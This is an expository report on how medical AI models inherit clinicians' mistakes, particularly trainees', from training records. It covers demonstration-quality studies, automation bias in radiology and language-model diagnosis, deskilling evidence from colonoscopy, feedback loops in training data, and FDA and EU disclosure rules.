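Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Suturing Tasks Automation Based on Skills Learned From Demonstrations*, asked 10 people to suture in a simulator. Four of them had surgical training and had used the robot before. The method learns from one demonstration at a time, so it can't average out a wobble by combining several people's attempts. It pulls the needle towards its goal and adds a learned push that reproduces the shape of the demonstrated path. When the robot repeated a suture in the same place, it succeeded 76 of 80 times, regardless of who had demonstrated it. When it sutured somewhere new, it succeeded about 91.5% of the time after learning from the more experienced people. Zhou and colleagues concluded that future systems should assess the demonstrator's skill.

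*Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning* (Long, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared human demonstrations with code-generated ones by training simulated surgical robots on each kind. It reported promising results for how efficiently the robots learned from the human demonstrations. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so the robots could practise as well as copy, and practice may have removed some of the demonstrators' bad habits.

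The closest test of cloning itself is an older study of ordinary robot arms. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) graded six operators as better, okay or worse and collected 50 demonstrations of each task from each operator. They then trained the same models on demonstrations from different groups of operators. One model used only the current situation as input, while another also used the previous few moments.

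| Who gave the demonstrations | Number | Cloning without memory | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two worse operators | 100 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Two better operators | 100 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Two worse and two better | 200 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7% | 84.0% |

*Success at placing a nut on a rod, in simulation*

Adding the worse operators' demonstrations to those of the better operators made the model without memory clearly worse, but the model with memory improved. Memory may help a model detect a missed grasp and recover, or follow one operator's style instead of blending several. The improvement is uncertain, though, because results varied by almost as much between repeated training runs. It could also come from having twice as much data.

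The last row suggests that the extra data would have been more useful if it had come from a skilled operator. Demonstrations from one experienced person trained a better robot than the same number from the mixed group did with either model. Part of that advantage may come from consistency, since one person tends to do the task the same way each time.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of operator. On an easier task, moving a can into a bin, a model without memory succeeded 56.7% of the time when trained on the worse operators' demonstrations, while a model with memory succeeded 92.0% of the time. The model without memory reached only 83.3% when trained on the better operators' demonstrations. Offline reinforcement learning, which can in principle learn from poor decisions, did badly. On the nut task, one such method's success rate fell from 32.0% to 15.3% when the worse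 operators' data was added to the better operators' data.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), which reports a test on the same recordings, notes that all six operators' demonstrations ended in success. So the "worse" operators were slow and wasteful, but they recovered from every miss. A trainee surgeon's mistakes may not end so well. The success rates are also five years old, and current models would probably score higher. Beliaev and colleagues' results with ILEED, which estimates each demonstrator's skill, came from the same kind of nut task.

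Demonstrations that look more skilled don't always train a better robot. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices controlled a robot hand while a display showed them one of three versions of it. Those who saw a version that emphasised the thumb and index finger succeeded in 441 of 600 attempts, compared with 320 of 600 for those who saw the hand's real shape. Their movements were also the most consistent on four of five measures. Yet their demonstrations produced the weakest robot of the three novice groups with one type of model and the strongest with another. Demonstrations can appear inconsistent when the model doesn't receive the cues the operator was following, so the paper recommends choosing the operator's display and the model's inputs together.

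## What harm can learned mistakes do, and how can developers find them?

The best-documented harm is that wrong AI advice leads doctors to wrong answers, and in most experiments it misleads inexperienced doctors the most. The evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI after using it is weaker and conflicting. Other harms, such as a trainee's mistake spreading to many hospitals or entering the next model's training data, are plausible but apparently unmeasured. Developers can find many learned mistakes by checking a model against something other than clinicians' records, and by comparing its results across clinicians with different levels of experience.

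### One mistake in many hospitals

A resident who misses complete heart block on an ECG endangers their own patients, and a supervisor may notice in time. A model with the same weakness misreads the same kind of ECG at every hospital that uses it. If 300 hospitals use the model and each sees 40 such patients a year, it gives wrong advice about 12,000 people a year.

Not every patient for whom a model gives bad advice would come to harm, because some doctors would ignore it. But a shared model also makes second opinions less useful. If two doctors each miss a diagnosis in 20% of cases, and their misses are independent, both will miss it in only 4% of cases. If both defer to a model that misses it in 20% of cases, both will miss it in 20%. A shared mistake is also harder to notice, because a hospital's bad results don't stand out if its neighbours use the same model.

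Streiffer and colleagues warned of this kind of spread when they trained a model on primary care visits. Such spread follows almost directly from how software works, but researchers don't seem to have published any cases of tracing a harmful recommendation in several hospitals back to trainees' records. The sensible precaution is to introduce a model in a few hospitals first and compare patients' results there with results at hospitals still waiting for it.

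### Mistakes that tests can't see

Developers often test a model on records they held back from training. If the same clinicians produced both sets of records, the test rewards the model for repeating their mistakes. For a question with two possible answers, suppose the model is wrong for a share $e_m$ of patients and the record is wrong for a share $e_r$. If the two make their errors independently, they agree for a share of patients equal to

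$$(1-e_m)(1-e_r) + e_m e_r$$

A model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of patients can look better or worse than that when it is tested against clinicians' records that are also right for 80%. If their errors are independent, the model and the records agree on 68% of patients, so the model looks worse than it is. If they are wrong about the same patients, they agree on every patient, and the model looks perfect.

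Developers therefore need a reference standard from outside the records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about each patient. A biopsy, the patient's later health, an expert panel or a clinical guideline can serve as the standard, though each has its own weaknesses.

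A biopsy is reliable, but doctors do one only when they suspect something. Suppose 100 women have breast cancer and radiologists recall 80 of them for a biopsy. A model that copied the radiologists flags 76 of those 80 and only 2 of the 20 they missed. Tested on the women who had biopsies, the model finds 95% of cancers, but it finds only 78% of all 100. Following every woman for a few years would reveal most of the cancers the radiologists missed.

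Outcomes can be checked for every patient, but they depend on how ill the patients were and on what other doctors did. An expert panel can judge cases that have no test result, although its members may overlook the same things as the doctors they are checking. Guidelines, which the Stanford researchers used to compare order lists, don't cover every decision and can be out of date.

Even with a good reference standard, one overall score can hide a mistake that only some clinicians make. In an invented example, a model has learned to miss complete heart block every time. The test set has 1,000 ECGs that show the condition, 600 read by residents and 400 by attendings. As in the earlier examples, residents miss it 87% of the time and attendings 10%.

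| The model's answer agrees with | ECGs read by residents | ECGs read by attendings | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading in the record | 87% | 10% | 56% |
| An accurate expert panel | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Results for a model that always misses complete heart block*

The model agrees more with residents than with attendings, but this is not visible in the overall agreement of 56%, which might just suggest a mediocre model. A developer can find the difference by splitting agreement by the reader's experience, before paying for a panel to determine which group was right. If the model agreed equally well with both groups, the split would not expose a learned mistake, because both groups might be making it too.

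To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, a developer running this kind of test needs roughly 140 patients with the disease in each group. If 2% of patients have the disease, that means about 7,000 records from trainees and 7,000 from attendings. Differences in case mix can make a model look better in one group, so the developer should compare patients who are about equally ill.

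### How wrong advice affects inexperienced readers

A clinician could catch a model's mistake before it reaches the patient. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how often this happens. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion for cancer, and showed them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

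A simple model can separate how much the readers relied on the advice from how good they were. Suppose a reader accepts the advice without question for a share $f$ of images and otherwise judges alone, with accuracy $p$. The reader's accuracy is then

$$c = f + (1-f)\,p \quad \text{with correct advice,} \qquad w = (1-f)\,p \quad \text{with wrong advice}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $f = c - w$, and then $p = w/(1-f)$.

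| Readers | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Implied reliance ($f$) | Implied accuracy alone ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

*The 2023 mammography experiment, with reliance and accuracy calculated from the published results*

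By this estimate, the very experienced readers did better when given wrong advice both because they accepted it less often and because they judged the images better on their own. The calculation assumes that the images with wrong advice were no harder than the others and that readers were equally likely to accept good and bad advice, but neither assumption is certain.

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct. A hospital that tested a model only on cases the model handles well would therefore see little difference between its junior and senior staff, and would learn nothing about what happens when the model is wrong.

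The inexperienced readers may have had good reason to rely on the advice. By these figures, advice that is right 70% of the time, as it was in the last 40 cases, would raise an inexperienced reader's accuracy from 49% to 62% and lower a very experienced reader's from 72% to 71%. Relying on advice is most dangerous when the model has learned the novices' own mistakes, because its advice is then wrong in the cases they can't judge for themselves.

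Such advice could also lead experienced doctors to make trainees' mistakes. Attendings who normally recognise 90% of heart blocks would recognise only 57% if they relied on a faulty ECG model as much as the very experienced radiologists relied on theirs.

Another 2023 mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found a strong association between AI suggestions and radiologists' decisions, but no significant difference in error between readers with more and less mammography experience. It was a pilot study, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

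A more recent study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), mostly supports the earlier result. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries) on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. Of the scans on which the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, so the finding that the most experienced readers were unaffected is tentative. In the mammography experiment, wrong advice clearly misled very experienced readers too.

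*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong AI output. It also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate than no advice.

Language models can have similar effects. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians saw a model's output on rare blood diseases and could then revise their diagnoses. When the output was biased, their answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse. The estimated odds ratio was 46, but its confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is unknown. The ratio also groups unchanged answers with worse ones, although keeping a correct answer is the right response to bad advice. The physicians tended to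 rate the biased output neutrally or negatively, which suggests they often sensed something was wrong.

Advice that arrives during a consultation may be harder to question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an AI that gave physicians suggestions while they interviewed a simulated patient, and reported signs that the physicians relied on it too much.

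Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the model's doesn't remove the model's influence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI had identified something they had overlooked, which is how the tool should help. Others did so because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When residents changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. The initial answer is still worth recording because it shows what the resident thought before seeing the AI's output.

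Explanations don't reliably help either. The review of medical education reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, and in the blood disease study, showing the model's reasoning didn't reduce the effect of biased output. A more direct safeguard is to test a model with the people who will use it, including trainees, and to use some cases that the model is known to get wrong.

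### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Doctors who use AI for months might also get worse at working without it. The evidence comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected polyps on the live video.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues included 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced endoscopists in Poland did without AI. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when they were using AI for some patients, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. This drop of 6 percentage points is large enough to matter for patients, but the study was observational, so other changes over those months, such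 as in the mix of patients, could explain part of it.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. Seven were inexperienced, having done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more than 1,000. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

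| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

*Colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm*

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After they stopped using it, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start.

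Most of the inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting gain, to 36.3%, comes from who was still taking part. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average detection rates. Among the other four, the rate barely changed, from 37.5% to 38.8%. A comparison that accounts for differences between doctors, but not between their patients, also shows almost no change (odds ratio 1.03).

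The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

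Another weakness of the measure is that endoscopists estimated polyp sizes themselves, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that inexperienced endoscopists may overestimate them. This could partly explain why the inexperienced group had higher rates than the experienced group in every phase. A model trained on these estimates would learn any overestimates, and testing it against the same doctors' estimates would not reveal the error.

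Other evidence is more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which endoscopists' detection rates without AI did not decline after their clinic introduced it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of endoscopists trained with AI and endoscopists trained conventionally, and concluded that training with AI improved the quality of later colonoscopies. The study included only six endoscopists, so the difference could easily reflect who happened to be in each group.

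Hospitals can watch for a loss of skill by having doctors do some cases without AI and tracking the results. In colonoscopy, this would do little harm when the endoscopists are experienced, since such endoscopists did not clearly benefit from AI in the Norwegian trial, but inexperienced ones would find fewer polyps without it.

### When a model's advice becomes training data

A hospital that uses a model also produces records that will be used to train the next one. If trainees follow the first model's wrong advice, their decisions will appear in those records as ordinary clinical judgement, and the second model will learn the mistake from more examples than the first one did.

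The first model in the earlier invented examples recommends the right treatment for the common condition and the wrong one for the night-time condition, which trainees mostly treat. Suppose trainees now accept its advice 60% of the time and experienced doctors 37% of the time, as the mammography experiment implied, and both groups otherwise decide as before.

| | Right treatment in the original records | Right treatment in records made with the model |
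|---|---|---|
| Common condition | 76% | 89% |
| Night-time condition | 47.5% | 22% |

*How one round of AI advice changes the training data in the invented examples*

The loop reinforces whatever the first model recommends, so it improves the records for one condition and worsens them for the other. It can also stop a correction from working. Giving trainees' records a weight of 0.25 originally raised the share of right treatment in the night-time data to 61%, enough for the model to recommend it. In the new records, the same weight gives only 33%. Excluding trainees' records would still work, but only just, because the experienced doctors are now right 57% of the time instead of 90%.

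If trainees also learn from the model, they may choose the wrong treatment even when they work without the model. This would make the loop worse than in the table, where their own judgement is assumed to stay the same.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop. The experiments show that wrong advice changes readers' answers, and the colonoscopy studies conflict on whether AI changes how doctors later work without it. Nobody seems to have tested the whole loop by training a second model on decisions made with the first model's advice and checking whether the second model made more mistakes.

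The remedy is mostly careful record-keeping. A hospital can store what the model recommended, whether the clinician saw it, and what the clinician had decided beforehand. Developers can then train on the earlier decision or leave out decisions that the model influenced. Withholding the advice for a small random sample would give cleaner data, but would be hard to justify if the model clearly helps patients.

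### Patients whom trainees treat

Some patients see trainees more often than others do. If a model learned about a group of patients mainly from trainees' records, its advice may be worst for that group. Removing those records to fix the problem can also remove those patients from the training data.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 speak little English. Trainees treat 80% of this group and 20% of everyone else. Removing the trainees' records leaves 200 patients who speak little English and 7,200 others, so the group's share falls from 10% to 2.7%. A model trained on the remaining records would copy better doctors but have much less data on these patients. If doctors place a certain order for 10% of them, the margin of error on that rate grows from about 2 percentage points to about 4.

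As a compromise, developers can give trainees' records a lower weight instead of dropping them, which keeps the trainees' patients in the data. Having experienced clinicians review a sample of the trainees' cases is better but more expensive, and it would also improve the labels.

This harm has been argued for but not demonstrated. Using their pruning method, Bovenzi and colleagues found small differences between patient groups in how far treatment departed from an inferred goal, but their data did not show whether trainees had treated those patients. To check this, a hospital would have to link the clinician's stage of training to the patient's background, which is sensitive information. European law now makes such checks somewhat easier. According to a summary of the June 2026 vote in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*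 (2026), developers may process personal data when it is strictly necessary to find and correct biases that could harm people's health, subject to safeguards.

### Learning from corrections

In many teaching hospitals, a radiology trainee drafts a report and an attending revises it. If the hospital keeps both versions, it has a record of the trainee's mistakes and the attending's corrections. Because both doctors looked at the same scan, comparing the versions isn't skewed by trainees and attendings seeing different patients.

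Developers can use the two versions in at least three ways. The simplest is to train only on the final report, which removes the mistakes that the attending caught. Another is to give a model the scan and the draft, and train it to predict the attending's edits. It can then check new drafts. The third is to train a model to score reports so that the final version gets a higher score than the draft. For a scan $x$, the penalty is

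$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{final}}) - r(x, y_{\text{draft}})\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the model scores the final report 2 points higher than the draft, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores the draft 2 points higher, the penalty is 2.13. The model learns most from the pairs it ranks wrongly, and it never has to treat the draft as correct.

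The method works only if the edits correct mistakes. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025) had the language model GPT-4o compare residents' drafts with attendings' final reports and look for three types of error, then compared its answers with an attending's. Its published examples include disagreements in both directions. In one breast imaging case, the resident wrote that an area was "less conspicuous" on further views, while the final report said that it had disappeared and was benign. GPT-4o called this an error, but the attending did not. In another case, GPT-4o found no difference, although the resident had left out a benign mass that the final report mentioned. A developer who treated every change of wording as a correction would also train the model to copy one attending's style.

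*RADAR* (2026), a test for AI systems that review reports on CT scans, shows how much work it takes to separate the two. Its developers built it in several steps:

1. GPT-4o listed the differences between preliminary and final reports.
2. An attending radiologist removed wrong suggestions, added differences that GPT-4o had missed, and rewrote each one as a short edit to the draft.
3. The team left out edits about changes since an earlier scan, because nobody can check those from a single scan.
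4. A radiologist with 10 years of experience after certification labelled each edit by type, by severity, and by whether they agreed with it.

The team also used GPT-5.2 to write plausible but wrong edits, and a radiologist checked them. Without enough wrong edits in the test, a system could score well by accepting every edit. If 90% were right, for example, it would score 90% without using the scan.

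The absence of an edit is harder to interpret, because an attending who reads a clean draft may look less carefully than one who starts without a draft. Suppose trainees overlook 200 of 1,000 small lung nodules, and attendings who have read the drafts catch half of those. The other 100 then appear as normal lung in both the draft and the final report, and a model would learn them as examples of a correct draft. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that each annotator work without knowing the others' decisions, but an attending who edits a trainee's draft has already seen the trainee's. Developers could estimate how many mistakes remain by having a second attending read a random sample of scans without the draft.

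Other parts of medicine also keep records of corrections. The pharmacists who intervened on residents' drug orders recorded the original order and what was wrong with it. Before training a model, a developer could group such corrections by the clinicians' year of training to see which mistakes are systematic.

### What developers have to disclose

A hospital deciding whether to buy a model would want to know which clinicians' decisions the model learned from. As of December 2026, neither American nor European rules clearly require developers to say how experienced those clinicians were.

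The most detailed requests are in the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025. If clinicians' judgements form the reference standard, the agency asks how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, what information they saw, and how the developer settled disagreements. It also asks how much the clinicians differed from one another and from their own earlier answers. For data labelled by people, it asks about the labellers' expertise and training and how the developer plans to handle wrong labels. These requests cover both training and test data.

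The guidance is not binding, and it was still a draft in the autumn. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. For generative AI, the FDA (2026) had published only a discussion paper, in August, which asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards.

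The draft also leaves a gap for models that copy treatment decisions. A doctor who orders two litres of fluid isn't labelling data, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the draft's questions about labellers don't apply. The FDA does ask developers to show that data from routine care are relevant and reliable, and a careful developer could describe the clinicians in that part of the submission. For subgroup results, the FDA lists patient and site characteristics such as age, sex, severity of disease, equipment and location, but not the treating clinician's experience.

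The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it does not specifically mention the qualifications of the people who label training data. It requires developers of high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor, to document where their training data came from and how they selected and labelled them. Developers give this documentation to assessors and regulators, so a hospital may never see it. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale to limit the risk of biased output feeding back into the system. This requirement may not cover a new model trained on a hospital's old records.

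These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments were in force by late July.

The duties may never apply in their current form. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the medical device rules. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that the reform would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific rules later. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, responded that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create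 new risks for patients. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a final text.

Medical journals have their own checklists. Under CLAIM, which covers AI in medical imaging, researchers should report the qualifications and training of the people who labelled the images and how much their labels varied. Under TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024 for models that predict diagnoses or outcomes, they should report the qualifications and demographic characteristics of anyone who judged a subjective outcome. Both checklists cover these people more directly than the AI Act does, but they apply to published research, and a company can sell a product without publishing a paper.

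| Rule or checklist | What it asks about the people behind the labels | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Number, qualifications, training and disagreements | Draft, not binding |
| EU AI Act | How the developer labelled the data, but not specifically who did it | Due to apply to medical devices from August 2028 |
| CLAIM | Qualifications, training and disagreements | Voluntary unless a journal requires it |
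| TRIPOD+AI | Qualifications and demographic characteristics, for subjective outcomes | Voluntary unless a journal requires it |

*Disclosure about the people who supplied labels*

Developers often can't disclose how experienced the clinicians were, even if they want to, because they don't have that information. MIMIC-IV does not contain it, and a company that buys de-identified records from hospitals may not receive it. A hospital could supply each clinician's stage of training at the time of each decision without giving names, and developers could then report it and test for its effects.
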